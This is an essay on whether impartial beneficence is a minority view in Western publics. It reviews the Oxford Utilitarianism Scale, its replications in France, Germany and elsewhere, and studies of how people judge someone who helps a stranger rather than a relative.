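# Impartial beneficence as a minority view within Western publics

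## What impartial beneficence asks of people

Impartial beneficence is the view that everyone's well-being matters equally and that people should promote it without favouring themselves or those close to them. It is the positive half of utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) uses the term for one of the two attitudes measured by the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, the paper's questionnaire. On this account, a thoroughly impartial person gives no priority to her own good, to her family, friends or compatriots, or even to human beings over other animals.

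One can hold this view without being a utilitarian. Utilitarians also deny that any moral rule limits what a person may do for the greater good, and many people who care about all of humanity would reject that. *The Disunity of Utilitarian Psychology* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues) gives the example of some forms of Christianity and Buddhism, which combine concern for all people, or all sentient beings, with a refusal to condone harming the innocent for a good cause.

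A parent with $5,500 to spare could buy her daughter a year of private tutoring. The girl already does reasonably well at school and would do slightly better with the help. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, an online introduction to the charitable movement, spending the same sum on insecticide-treated bednets in the world's poorest countries saves one child's life on average.

An impartialist would have her give the $5,500 away. Tutoring would help her daughter, but saving a child's life does far more good, and it makes no difference which child is hers. If she has another $5,500 next year, the same reasoning applies, and a strict utilitarian would have her keep giving for as long as strangers gain even slightly more than she and her daughter lose. Most people give far less. Kahane and colleagues put the median yearly gift to charity in the United Kingdom at £168, against a median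 salary of around £27,000. A tenth of that salary, the share that many committed donors pledge, would be 16 times the median gift, and arguably even that falls well short of the strict ideal.

### Partiality, special obligations and going beyond duty

Partiality means giving more weight to the interests of people with whom one has a special tie. Few would call it a vice in the parent, and many would say she owes it to her daughter. A duty like this, owed to one child and not to children in general, is a special obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* contrasts it with natural duties, which everyone owes to everyone. If you know that someone has poisoned the drink of the stranger next to you at a bar, you have a duty to warn her, and so does anyone else who knows and can reach her. That duty is explained by the stranger's being a person, while the parent's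 duty is explained by her relationship with her daughter. The parent need not think that her daughter is worth more than a child in Malawi, and she would probably admit that the child in Malawi needs the money more.

Impartialists have long tried to make room for this. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued that family affection serves the general good. People naturally care for those near them, he said, and others come to rely on that care. Someone who stifled this affection would have little left from which to develop a wider benevolence. Parents are also usually better placed than anyone else to help their own children. These arguments defend bedtime stories quite well but tutoring much less well, because they justify a parent in favouring her daughter only when that is the best way to do good, and spending the $5,500 on bednets would do more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy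 entry illustrates the disagreement with a choice between providing x units of good to a friend and x+1 units to a stranger, with no further effects on your character or the friendship. A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, must choose the stranger, while common-sense morality gives the friendship weight of its own.

Other acts are good to do but not required. Philosophers call them supererogatory, after a word for paying out more than is due in the Latin text of the parable of the Good Samaritan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) traces the modern discussion to J. O. Urmson in 1958. Urmson had in mind cases like the soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save the men around him, which is admirable, though nobody could have blamed him for not doing it.

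Many people would put the parent's donation in the same class, but others would not. If she sends the money abroad, one observer may think she has done her duty, another that she has done something admirable but optional, and a third that she has let her daughter down. Only the first accepts the full demand of impartial beneficence. Researchers cannot distinguish the first observer from the second by asking only whether it is good to help distant strangers, and this matters a great deal for any count of impartialists.

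### Three claims about equality

Talk of impartiality often runs together three claims:

- (a) Every person's life has equal worth.
- (b) Someone distributing help from a neutral position should treat people equally.
- (c) Each of us must give strangers the same weight as ourselves and our families.

Claim (c) is strong impartialism. It makes favouring family, friends or compatriots wrong in one's own life, and not only in public office.

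A person can accept (a) and (b) and reject (c) without contradiction. Suppose the parent works for a health ministry, where she decides which districts get bednets first, and her cousin lives in one of them. She thinks that the lives in every district are worth the same and that her post requires her to act accordingly, so she knows it would be corrupt to move his district up the list for his sake. On Saturday she still pays the tutor. The political philosopher Brian Barry, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), described consequentialism as extending to all conduct the impartiality that common sense requires only of judges and bureaucrats in their official capacities.

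Treating people equally, in (b), allows giving them different things. A judge who sent every defendant to prison for a year, guilty or innocent, would treat them all the same but would not treat them as equals. The official may send more nets to the district with more malaria, but she may not let her own ties decide where they go.

Sidgwick thought it self-evident that one person's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", but he did not take this to settle how anyone should act. To get from (a) to (c), he added a separate principle, that a rational being is bound to aim at good in general and not merely at some part of it. The philosopher Thomas Nagel disputes this extra step. He grants the claim about the universe but asks why it should govern everything we do, given that each of us also has a life of our own to lead. A parent can agree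 that, seen from nowhere in particular, her daughter is one child among many millions, and still deny that she has to take that view when deciding what to do with her savings.

The case for impartial beneficence is that it is hard to say why a personal relationship should give someone a greater claim to help. William Godwin wrote in 1793 that if he could save only one person from a burning building, he should save Archbishop Fénelon, whose books would benefit thousands, rather than the chambermaid, even if she were his own mother. He asked what magic there was in the pronoun "my". Peter Singer's 1972 argument makes it harder to dismiss Godwin's example as a rare emergency, because anyone in a rich country who could prevent a death by donating is in effect always in the rescuer's position.

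Opponents reply that the conclusion discredits the premise. Bernard Williams held that a morality undermines people's integrity if it forbids them to treat their own projects and attachments as special, and he seems to have thought it a kind of moral error even to consider sacrificing one's wife for impersonal justice. Samuel Scheffler argues that, for creatures like us, valuing anything almost unavoidably involves some partiality. Other philosophers reply in a more conciliatory way, by applying impartiality to moral rules instead of to single acts. A rule that parents look after their own children favours no particular parent or child, and everyone might have reason to accept it. These philosophers judge the rule impartially but let parents be partial under it, so they reject (c) as it applies to the parent's choice.

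Rejecting (c) does not justify unlimited favouritism. Cottingham (1998), in *Impartiality*, observes that the Kantian tradition, which bases impartiality on fairness and equal respect for persons, tends to leave open how much partiality it allows. Seglow (2017), in *Parental partiality and justice*, describes attempts to set the limit by restricting parents' rights to what a particular kind of valuable relationship with a child requires. Such a view permits reading to your daughter but may not permit buying her an advantage over other children. So the parent could conclude that she ought to give away some of the $5,500, perhaps most of it, without conceding that strangers matter as much to her as her daughter does.

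### Altruism without impartiality

Someone who gives up a great deal for others is altruistic, but whether they are impartial depends on who those others are. A soldier who dies for his country, for example, does so for one group of people, often while fighting another.

*The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles 2007) suggests that these two features of the soldier may have evolved together. It simulated populations of early foragers in which each individual could be altruistic or not, and hostile to other groups or not. Altruists helped their own group at a loss to themselves, and hostile individuals lost the gains of peaceful exchange with neighbours, so neither trait did well alone. Individuals with both traits became fighters, and groups with many fighters tended to win wars and repopulate the losers' land. The simulated populations spent most of their time with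 either many hostile altruists or many tolerant non-altruists. Tolerant altruists, the nearest thing in the model to impartial benefactors, stayed rare. The simulation shows only what could have happened in prehistory, but its distinction between altruism and tolerance is sound, and evidence that people are generous does not by itself show that they are impartial.

Self-sacrifice and impartiality don't always go together. Kahane and colleagues imagine a man who would risk his life without hesitation for a drowning child but sees no reason to give up his affluent way of living for children he will never meet. They also mention an egoist who hardly distinguishes between strangers and his closest relatives because he cares about neither. He is impartial among other people, but he isn't beneficent because he cares only about himself.

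### Effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Singer's work inspired it, and a group in Oxford named it in 2011. By the movement's own account, tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries now apply its ideas, typically by choosing a career for its effect on others or by giving a fixed share of their income to charities chosen on the basis of evidence.

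The effective altruism movement's official statements stop short of (c), though it is a natural place to look for strong impartialists. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) calls the movement "tentatively" impartial about what counts as doing good and says that it makes no claim about how much anyone must sacrifice. MacAskill led the drafting of this definition, which most of the movement's leaders endorsed. Of the leaders who answered a 2015 survey, 80 per cent opposed including an obligation to sacrifice. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *What is effective altruism?* leaves individuals to decide what significant personal action means for them. *Four values at the heart of effective altruism* (2022), from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes special concern for one's family as "reasonable and good", but asks people to give equal weight to everyone's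 interests when trying to do good in general. This view combines (a) and (b), with the charity budget as the neutral position.

Official wording is weak evidence of what members believe, though. MacAskill says he wanted a definition that would not put off people who doubt that they have strong duties to help. Members' survey answers are better evidence of whether they accept such duties.

### "Parochial" and "minority"

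Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, used the acronym WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) for the populations that supply most of psychology's research subjects. Citing an analysis of leading journals from 2003 to 2007, they reported that 96 per cent of subjects came from Western industrialised countries with 12 per cent of the world's population. Their review of comparative studies found that people from these societies are often outliers, in areas ranging from visual illusions to fairness. They also described differences within the West, between Americans and other Westerners and between university-educated Americans and other Americans. A value can therefore be typical of the students who fill in psychologists' questionnaires but unusual among the wider public. The review does not show this for impartial beneficence, because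 the researchers set aside personal values as something everyone already expects to vary.

A value can be called "parochial" because of its content or because of who holds it, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. Choi and Bowles use the word for hostility to outsiders, and it is used more loosely for any value whose content favours one's own group. Impartial beneficence is about as far from parochial in content as a value can be. But a value can also be parochial because only a narrow group holds it, and a small and unusual group could be the only people who think that everyone on earth counts equally. That would not prove them mistaken, but it would give them a reason to listen to outsiders. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes "closed" impartiality, in which a group weighs only its own members' perspectives, from "open" impartiality, which also considers the views of people outside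 it. According to an openDemocracy essay on his work, outsiders can reveal biases hidden in the group's choice of principles.

Calling impartial beneficence a minority view can mean several things. It might mean that fewer than half of people agree with a statement of it. But agreeing with a statement requires little commitment, and the number who agree depends on the wording. Many people who would reject (c) will agree with a sentence that expresses (a). Kahane and colleagues note that lay people who endorse utilitarian principles in the abstract do not tend to reject the opposing principles of rights and duties.

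It might also mean that fewer than half of people act on the view consistently. The figures for charitable giving leave little doubt about that, but they don't show that fewer than half hold the view, because people fall short of ideals they sincerely hold. Even avowed utilitarians admit that they do not live up to this one.

The remaining possibility is that fewer than half put impartial beneficence above loyalty when the two conflict. This is the sense closest to (c). The parent may agree on a questionnaire that everyone's well-being matters equally, and she may donate to a malaria charity every December, but neither shows what she thinks she ought to do with the $5,500 when the tutor's bill arrives.

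## How impartial beneficence differs from willingness to harm, and how many endorse it

For years, psychologists studied utilitarian thinking mostly through sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can harm or kill one person to save several, and seldom asked people what they owed to distant strangers. In the best-known dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a bystander off a footbridge into its path. Researchers counted pushing as the utilitarian answer, since one death is better than five, and refusing as the deontological answer, after the family of theories that put duties and rights before results. The psychologist Joshua Greene, whose work shaped the field, held that people refuse because of a quick emotional reaction and that accepting the sacrifice takes effortful reasoning.

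Studies then repeatedly found that people who accepted the sacrifice tended to score higher on psychopathy, a set of traits that includes callousness and a readiness to manipulate others. This was puzzling, because utilitarians are supposed to care about everyone's good and psychopaths care only about their own. Other research reviewed by Kahane and colleagues tied the same answers to libertarian politics and egoism. People's answers also depended on things an impartial person would ignore. They accepted a sacrifice more readily when they stood to gain from it, and they were more likely to save compatriots than foreigners and relatives than strangers.

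In 2015 Kahane and colleagues tested whether people who accept more sacrifices in the usual dilemmas also show more impartial concern. Their measures of this concern included how much people would give to relieve suffering in poor countries, whether they objected to favouring compatriots over distant strangers, and how far they identified with humanity as a whole. People who accepted more sacrifices scored no higher on these measures, and sometimes lower. Controlling for antisocial traits did not reveal a positive link.

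The footbridge case has little in common with the parent's choice between bednets and a tutor. The person who pushes the bystander gives up no money and no kidney, and the six people in danger are usually all strangers to him and all close by. He therefore doesn't have to choose between himself and others, or between those near to him and those far away. The dilemma tests his attitude to instrumental harm, which is harming an innocent person as a means to a greater benefit for others.

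The old labels therefore gave some strange results. Kahane and colleagues imagine a woman who gives most of her money to charities in poor countries, eats no meat and has donated a kidney to a stranger, but who recoils from pushing anyone off a bridge. The usual method would assign her a strong deontological bias, and would assign a strong utilitarian bias to a psychopath who would push without qualms.

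In March 2017 an effective altruism club at a Canadian university invited Peter Singer to speak over the internet. The club existed because of his arguments for giving, but disability activists, angry at his view that killing a severely disabled newborn can be right, stopped him from speaking. A consistent utilitarian accepts both his case for giving and his view on killing, but an audience member could easily have admired the first and hated the second.

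### The nine statements

Kahane and colleagues built the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to measure impartial beneficence and willingness to harm separately. They began with more than 200 dilemmas and statements from earlier studies. Most were variations on the trolley problem, so they turned to the philosophical literature to fill the gaps and ended up with 94 statements. Eleven moral philosophers, including Singer and opponents of every form of consequentialism, rated how well each statement separated utilitarians from other people and suggested better wording. The team kept 77 statements.

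Next, 960 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, rated their agreement with all 77 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers then used factor analysis, which groups statements whose ratings rise and fall together, and found four clusters: making sacrifices to help others, harming people for the greater good, traditional rules about matters such as sex and punishment, and lying and promise-keeping. They dropped the statements about honesty because few people of any outlook think that lying is never allowed, and those about tradition because many people who reject traditional sexual morality are nothing like utilitarians.

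Nine statements survived. Five of them measure impartial beneficence:

- A person must give up a leg if that is the only way to save someone else's life in an emergency.
- We should feel bound to give a kidney to someone whose kidneys have failed, because one is enough to stay healthy.
- People should care equally about the well-being of everyone on earth, and "should not favor" those who are physically or emotionally close to them.
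- Failing to help someone is as wrong as harming them yourself.
- It is wrong to keep money you don't really need if you could give it to causes that would do a great deal of good with it.

Four measure instrumental harm:

- Harming an innocent person is right if it is a necessary means of helping several others.
- A short period of political oppression is justified if nothing else will secure the people's well-being and happiness.
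- Torturing an innocent person is permissible if it would provide the information needed to stop a bomb from killing hundreds.
- Innocent people sometimes have to die as collateral damage so that more people survive overall.

The *Oxford Utilitarianism Scale* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2018) alternates the two kinds of statement. Each person receives an average score for each kind, from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral.

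The statements about legs, kidneys and money are about what a person must do, or would be wrong not to do. Someone who thinks that donating a kidney is wonderful but optional should therefore disagree with the kidney statement. This wording helps separate people who think that helping strangers is a duty from people who think it is good but not required.

### How the two attitudes relate

Utilitarian thinking is not a single trait in ordinary people, because their answers to the nine statements don't all rise and fall together. In the clearest comparison, Ambrasė, Hendrickx and colleagues (2025) tested one-cluster and two-cluster models of these answers in *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale*. The two-cluster model scored .923 and the one-cluster model .382 on an index of fit that runs up to 1, where researchers usually want at least .90.

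Correlations show the same thing. A correlation of 1 means two scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means knowing one doesn't help predict the other. After settling on the scale, Kahane and colleagues gave it to another 282 people from Mechanical Turk and found a correlation of .14 between beneficence and harm, so the two scores shared about 2 per cent of their variation. In the earlier group of 960, the correlation was .04.

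Later studies also found only a weak correlation between the two halves of the scale. In *The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale*, Carron, Blanc and colleagues (2023) gave a French version to 552 people and found a correlation of .07. In *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2021) found .13 among 15,420 people, most of them Argentine, recruited through social media. Even these figures may be slightly too high. Agreement counts as the utilitarian answer on all nine statements, so anyone with a habit of agreeing will score high on both halves.

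The two attitudes also belong to different sorts of people. The table gives correlations from the group of 282.

| Measure | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern (sympathy for others) | .33 | −.16 |
| Identification with all humanity | .33 | −.19 |
| Psychopathy | no clear relation | .30 |
| Religiosity | .15 | no clear relation |
| Imagined gift to a charity for poor countries | .40 | no clear relation |
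| Support for protecting the environment for future people | .14 | −.21 |
| Agreement with an explicit statement of utilitarianism | .37 | .16 |

Psychopathy is associated with willingness to harm but not with impartial beneficence. This resolves the original puzzle, because the trolley researchers had measured only the half of utilitarianism that people low in sympathy find easier to accept. Religious people are slightly more favourable to impartial beneficence than others are, although churches have often denounced utilitarianism. Their support is consistent with the Gospels' many teachings about strangers and about giving up one's goods.

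Kahane and colleagues asked participants to imagine they had received a $100 bonus and could give any part of it to a charity working in poor countries, with their employer adding twice whatever they gave. The average gift was about $32. People with high beneficence scores offered more, but people who endorsed harming some for the good of others offered no more than anyone else, even though no real money was at stake.

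Several of these patterns have held up in Europe. In France, Carron and colleagues found almost the same correlations with empathic concern, .29 for impartial beneficence and −.15 for willingness to harm, and again only willingness to harm correlated with psychopathy. In Germany, Ambrasė and colleagues found that impartial beneficence correlated with empathic concern in two groups, at .30 and .33, but willingness to harm had no clear relation to it in either.

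A Turkish version gave the opposite result. According to Carron and colleagues, impartial beneficence correlated with psychopathy and a lack of empathic concern, while willingness to harm correlated with empathy. They suggest that culture may explain the difference, and note that the Turkish participants were all students. That is possible, but the Turkish pattern is close to an exact mirror image of the others, so researchers would first want to rule out a mistake in translation or scoring.

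Navajas and colleagues tested the distinction outside trolley problems by asking people to judge five cases from the COVID-19 crisis. Three weighed public health against privacy, public gatherings, or loyalty to a friend who had broken quarantine. The others asked whether younger patients should get ventilators before older ones, and whether scientists could relax the protection of laboratory animals to speed up a vaccine. People who scored high on either instrumental harm or impartial beneficence tended to put public health first in the first three cases. In the other two, those high on instrumental harm tended to favour the young patients and the faster vaccine, while those high on impartial beneficence tended to resist both. The researchers found the same division in 1,300 Americans, after registering their predictions in advance.

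Still, people with higher beneficence scores were somewhat more willing to accept a sacrifice in trolley-type cases, with a correlation of about .2 in the American group of 282 and about .1 in Germany and Latin America. This puzzled Kahane and colleagues, whose 2015 study had shown no such link. They wondered whether this was because the new dilemmas asked what a third person should do, while the old ones asked what "you" should do. Some people who would push a bystander to save five people do seem to be moved by concern for the five.

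### Why philosophers are different

The two attitudes do go together among people who specialize in ethics. Kahane and colleagues gave the scale to 81 graduate students and academics in moral philosophy and found a correlation of .75 between impartial beneficence and willingness to harm. In this group, a person who thinks she owes a stranger a kidney probably also thinks it is acceptable for innocent people to die for the greater good.

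This makes sense if philosophers try to apply a theory consistently. Kahane and colleagues suggest that people may arrive at utilitarianism by two routes. Some begin with unusually strong sympathy for everyone and come to accept harm because their principle seems to require it. Others begin with little aversion to harm and few traditional scruples, and adopt impartial concern when they look for a system to replace the morality they have rejected. If that is right, the second group should give less to charity than the first, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

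Philosophy may also attract people whose attitudes are already aligned. The correlation was about as strong among the graduate students (.74) as among their seniors (.78), so whatever produces it takes effect by graduate school. The figure may also be partly due to how the team recruited its experts. It wrote to mailing lists at utilitarian-leaning institutions, including the Centre for Effective Altruism, and at others known for opposing utilitarianism, including a conservative bioethics centre. Recruiting from both ends of a debate makes a correlation look stronger than it would in the whole profession. The gap between .75 and .14 is too large for this to explain all of it, but the correlation in an ordinary philosophy department might well fall somewhere in between.

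Philosophers are a poor guide to how common impartialism is among everyone else. The share of the public that accepts pushing the bystander can't be used to estimate the share that accepts strong impartialism, and most research before 2015 provides almost no evidence about the latter.

### How many people lean towards impartial beneficence

Kahane and colleagues divided the 282 participants into four groups by whether they scored on the high or low side of the midpoint on the beneficence and harm halves of the scale. Fifty people were high on both, 67 on beneficence only and 47 on harm only, while the largest group, 118 people, was low on both. In total, 117 people (41 per cent) were high on beneficence. Most of them were low on harm, so the typical person with impartial leanings in this sample was not a utilitarian.

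The figure of 41 per cent slightly overstates endorsement. The four groups add up to exactly 282, with no separate category for people who scored exactly 4, and there must have been some. In the same paper, Kahane and colleagues report that 35 per cent of the group, about 99 people, scored above 4 on beneficence. The other 18 or so people included in the 41 per cent probably averaged exactly 4 and were counted as high scorers. So 41 per cent is best read as the share at or above the midpoint. In the earlier and larger group of 960, 39 per cent scored above the midpoint.

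Far fewer people meet a stricter test, an average score of 5 or more, which means agreeing at least slightly with the statements as a whole. In each group, 16 per cent reached that level on impartial beneficence, compared with 9 and 5 per cent on willingness to harm. Only about 1 person in 20 averaged 5 or more across all nine statements. Impartial beneficence is thus the more popular part of utilitarianism, but it was still a minority view among these mostly college-educated internet workers.

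In Europe the picture is less tidy.

| Participants | Average beneficence | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, 960 people (Kahane and colleagues) | 3.75 | 3.37 |
| Mechanical Turk, 282 people (Kahane and colleagues) | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| France, 552 people (Carron and colleagues) | 4.10 | 3.19 |
| Germany, 378 people in 2019 (Ambrasė and colleagues) | 4.33 | 3.19 |
| Germany, 348 people in 2022–23 (Ambrasė and colleagues) | 4.09 | 3.31 |

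Every group leaned against instrumental harm to a similar degree. The French and German averages for impartial beneficence were above the midpoint. The 2019 German group's average of 4.33 very likely means that more than half of its members leaned towards impartial beneficence, at least slightly. It would be hard to call the view a minority one in that group.

But the participants were unusual. The French participants were volunteers with an average age of 22, and 83 per cent were women. The Germans answered posters, flyers and university emails in Tübingen, a university town with one of the youngest populations in the country. In the 2019 group, about 70 per cent called themselves social democrats, ecologists or socialists, and fewer than 9 per cent conservatives or nationalists.

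The sample's makeup matters because sex and politics both have some connection with beneficence scores. German women averaged 4.35 and German men 4.07. The American participants showed no difference between the sexes, but Democrats averaged 3.77 and Republicans 3.32. A Tübingen sample with the politics of Germany as a whole would probably have scored lower. I don't expect composition to account for the whole gap, though, since even the American Democrats averaged below the midpoint.

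### The statement about favouring those close to us

A beneficence score averages a person's responses to five statements that express rather different opinions. As Kahane and colleagues acknowledge, three of the statements concern self-sacrifice, one compares failing to help with doing harm, and only one is about treating strangers and loved ones alike. That last statement comes closest to strong impartialism.

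The original beneficence cluster had 11 statements, including two more about partiality. One held that it would be morally better to save three strangers' children than one's own child. The other held that helping people who suffer in a faraway country is as important as helping those in one's own neighbourhood. The team dropped both because people's answers to them were only loosely tied to the rest of the cluster. That is a sound reason when building a short, coherent scale, but it is unfortunate here because the statement about saving children is a very direct test of strong impartialism.

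Even the surviving statement, about favouring those close to oneself, is only loosely related to the score. In the group of 282, it had the lowest loading of the five statements on their common factor, .38 compared with .74 for the kidney statement. That factor therefore accounted for only about 14% (.38 squared) of the variation in people's answers to it.

Someone can have a high average score while rejecting the statement against favouritism. Suppose the parent strongly agrees that failing to help is as bad as doing harm (7), agrees that people should give away money they don't need (6), is neutral about the statements on legs and kidneys (4 each), and strongly disagrees that she should not favour those close to her (1). Her average is 4.4, which is above the midpoint, yet she can go on paying the tutor as long as she thinks her daughter needs the lessons. A man who strongly agrees that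 favouring those close to him is wrong (7) but slightly disagrees with each of the other statements (3) averages 3.8 and counts as low. Raising the cutoff to 5 does not solve the problem, because someone who answers 1 to the statement about favouritism and 6 to the other four still reaches it.

Answers to the single statement are therefore more useful here than the total. Ambrasė and colleagues report averages of 4.27 for the 2019 German group and 4.22 for the 2022–23 group, both just on the agreeing side of neutral. Women averaged 4.4 and men 4.0. Averages don't show what share of people agreed, but the answers were widely spread, with a standard deviation of about 1.75 on a seven-point scale, so many people must have agreed and many disagreed.

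That is more support than one might expect for a statement that condemns favouring one's own family. Part of the explanation may be that the statement combines two claims. The first is that people should take a moral perspective and care equally about everyone, which sounds much like the idea that every life has equal worth. The second is that they should not show favouritism. A student who strongly agrees with the first but doubts the second can give only one rating, and may well choose a 5. She may also take "a moral perspective" to mean a neutral one, like that of a judge or an aid official, rather than the one she takes when deciding whom to help in her own life.

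The other German answers give a further reason for caution, because they suggest that people may accept a duty more readily when they don't expect to have to perform it. Both women and men agreed more strongly that they must give up a leg in an emergency (4.46 and 4.16) than that it is wrong to keep money they don't need (4.07 and 3.69), although losing a leg would ordinarily be considered the greater sacrifice. Hardly anyone will ever face that emergency, but anyone with spare money could give it away now.

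The total can also change when views on partiality don't. Between 2019 and 2022–23, the average German beneficence score fell from 4.33 to 4.09. Ambrasė and colleagues traced the fall mainly to the statement that failing to help is as wrong as doing harm, where the average dropped from 4.65 to 3.83. Opinion about favouring those close to us barely changed. They suggest that people had grown tired of pandemic appeals to protect others, or perhaps that the war in Ukraine had changed how they thought about failing to help. However, the two surveys sampled different people, so it's possible that nobody changed their mind.

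### Is the scale measuring something utilitarian?

The philosopher Emilian Mihailov has raised a different objection, based on Kantian ethics. Kantians also think that every human being matters and that we have a duty to promote other people's happiness, so they could agree with much of the beneficence half of the scale without being utilitarians. Mihailov concludes that this half does not pick out distinctively utilitarian judgement and needs substantial revision, and that psychologists should look for several sources of impartial concern instead of attributing it all to one theory.

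He has a point about the name, because a high beneficence score on its own is weak evidence that someone is a utilitarian. Kahane and colleagues would agree, since on their account being a utilitarian takes both impartial beneficence and willingness to harm. They also found that religious people, who are not generally thought of as utilitarians, score slightly higher on beneficence than others.

Philosophers' answers suggest that the overlap may be smaller in practice than in theory. The 22 experts who described their view as Kantian or otherwise deontological scored well below the consequentialists on beneficence. But only 4 of the 22 called themselves Kantians, which is too few to show how Kantians in general would answer.

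Ambrasė and colleagues defend the scale against a related proposal to revise it or split its beneficence half into separate measures of general beneficence, self-sacrifice, and acts and omissions. They argue that a utilitarian judges acts only by their consequences and so must treat failing to help as comparable to doing harm. Separating the statement about failing to help from the others would therefore distort the picture of utilitarianism.

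This is a good defence of the scale as a measure of utilitarian leanings, but it does not help much with counting people who reject partiality. A person can think that letting someone drown is as bad as drowning him and still rescue her own child first. Mihailov's objection matters little for such a count, because a Kantian or a Catholic who sincerely believes that nobody should favour those close to them is an impartialist, whatever his reasons. The difficulty is finding out whether he believes it, and a split scale with several statements about family and friends would help with that more than the present one.

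### From online volunteers to the public

None of these studies was designed to estimate how many Americans, Germans or French people hold the view. Mechanical Turk workers choose their own tasks, so they are not a random sample. In the group of 282, 80 per cent had attended college and 63 per cent were women. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way, and self-selection adds an error of unknown size. The skew in education may matter less than it seems, because education was unrelated to beneficence scores within the group, but other traits that lead people to fill in questionnaires for small payments could still be related to the scores.

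Navajas and colleagues gave the scale to 1,300 Americans who matched the national population in age, gender and ethnicity. They used it to predict answers to the pandemic cases, not to count impartialists. Anyone who wanted a national figure could start with a similar sample, preferably after restoring the statement about the three strangers' children to the scale.

The scale also measures opinions, not conduct. The scores suggest only that somewhat more than a third of people in the American online groups leaned towards several demanding views about helping others, and that about one in six did so with any firmness. An unknown part of each share would still put family first.

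The same 282 people also answered questions that bear more directly on impartial beneficence. Kahane and colleagues described three people who had a chance to promote the greater good and chose not to. The cases concerned making sacrifices to help distant strangers, making sacrifices to prevent harm to animals, and giving to charity without putting one's own country first. Participants rated how wrong each refusal was, from 1 (not at all wrong) to 7 (very wrong), and the average was 2.34.

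The participants also read a full statement of utilitarianism, which includes the claim that our own interests and those of our family and friends never count for more than anyone else's. Their average agreement was almost exactly neutral, at 2.99 on a five-point scale. So participants were, on average, undecided about impartiality as a principle, but fairly sure that a person who failed to live by it in a specific case had done little wrong. None of the cases involved a choice between a relative and a stranger, where one would expect participants to be even more forgiving.

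## How people judge someone who helps a stranger instead of a relative

In *What We Owe to Family*, McManus et al. (2020) gave Americans from Mechanical Turk short stories about someone helping another person and asked how morally good a person the helper was. In one story, John helps a woman carry her furniture into a flat down the hall. She is either a stranger or a cousin he hasn't seen or spoken to for years. In two more versions, both women are moving in, and John helps one rather than the other.

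In the first study, John helped a newcomer, either a stranger or his cousin, carry a sofa. Participants thought slightly better of him for helping the stranger when only one newcomer needed help, but better of him for helping his cousin when both did.

The table gives the average ratings of moral goodness. The effect size, d, is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the ratings. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

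| Study | Scale | One in need: helps stranger | One in need: helps relative | d | Both in need: chooses stranger | Both in need: chooses relative | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (209 people) | 1–7 | 6.27 | 6.07 | 0.17 | 4.91 | 5.35 | 0.38 |
| 2 (193 people) | 1–5 | 4.24 | 4.02 | 0.25 | 3.07 | 3.38 | 0.35 |
| 3 (304 people) | 1–5 | 4.24 | 4.14 | 0.10 | 3.02 | 3.45 | 0.46 |
| 4 (305 people) | 1–9 | 7.73 | 7.63 | 0.07 | 5.80 | 6.35 | 0.35 |
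| 5, everyday stories (192 people) | 1–7 | 6.22 | 6.05 | 0.14 | 4.56 | 5.33 | 0.64 |

In the first two studies, each participant read eight stories, two of each kind, and never the same story twice. The second study repeated the first with a scale that ran only from "not at all good" to "extremely good", because no average rating in the first had fallen below neutral. The third and fourth added stories about people who helped nobody, and the fourth also asked whether the person had met an obligation. The fifth compared everyday stories with stories about people doing a job.

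In all five studies, people preferred John when he chose his cousin. The evidence that they give extra credit for helping a lone stranger is much weaker. In the published analysis, this effect was statistically significant in the first two studies and when the researchers pooled their results, but not in Studies 3 and 4 or the everyday stories of Study 5. In his doctoral dissertation, *From Moral Psychology to Methods Morale*, McManus (2023) reanalyzed the data with simpler tests and found the effect in Studies 3 and 5 as well. The effect is probably real but very small, since whether it appears depends on the choice of test.

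Participants did not think badly of John for choosing the stranger. On every scale with a negative side, his average rating stayed on the positive side of neutral. Choosing the stranger lowered his ratings for trustworthiness more than for goodness. In Study 4, trustworthiness fell by 0.90 points on the nine-point scale and goodness by about 0.55 points.

### Duties met and duties broken

McManus et al. explain the reversal by what people think John owes each woman. He doesn't owe it to a stranger to spend an afternoon carrying her furniture, so helping her is supererogatory and earns him credit. He does owe something to a cousin, even one he has lost touch with, so helping her is closer to doing what he ought to do, and helping someone else instead breaks a duty.

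People also thought worse of John for neglecting a cousin than for neglecting a stranger, as that explanation predicts. Some participants read that he stayed in his flat and played video games while his neighbour struggled with her boxes. In Study 4, participants rated him 4.28 out of 9 on average when the neighbour was his cousin and 4.80 when she was a stranger, with 5 as neutral (d = 0.34). Studies 3 and 5 found a difference in the same direction, with effect sizes of 0.16 and 0.39.

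In Study 4, whether John helped anyone affected his score far more than whom he helped. He scored 5.80 when he helped a stranger instead of his cousin, and 4.28 when he played video games instead of helping her. That gap is nearly three times as large as the gap between helping the stranger and helping the cousin.

Participants in Study 4 also rated how far John had violated or fulfilled an obligation. They rated him as fulfilling his obligation less when he helped a stranger than when he helped his cousin, whether only one of them needed help (6.52 against 6.89) or both did (5.20 against 6.27). Perceived obligation predicted the moral ratings even after the researchers controlled for how common and expected the behaviour was.

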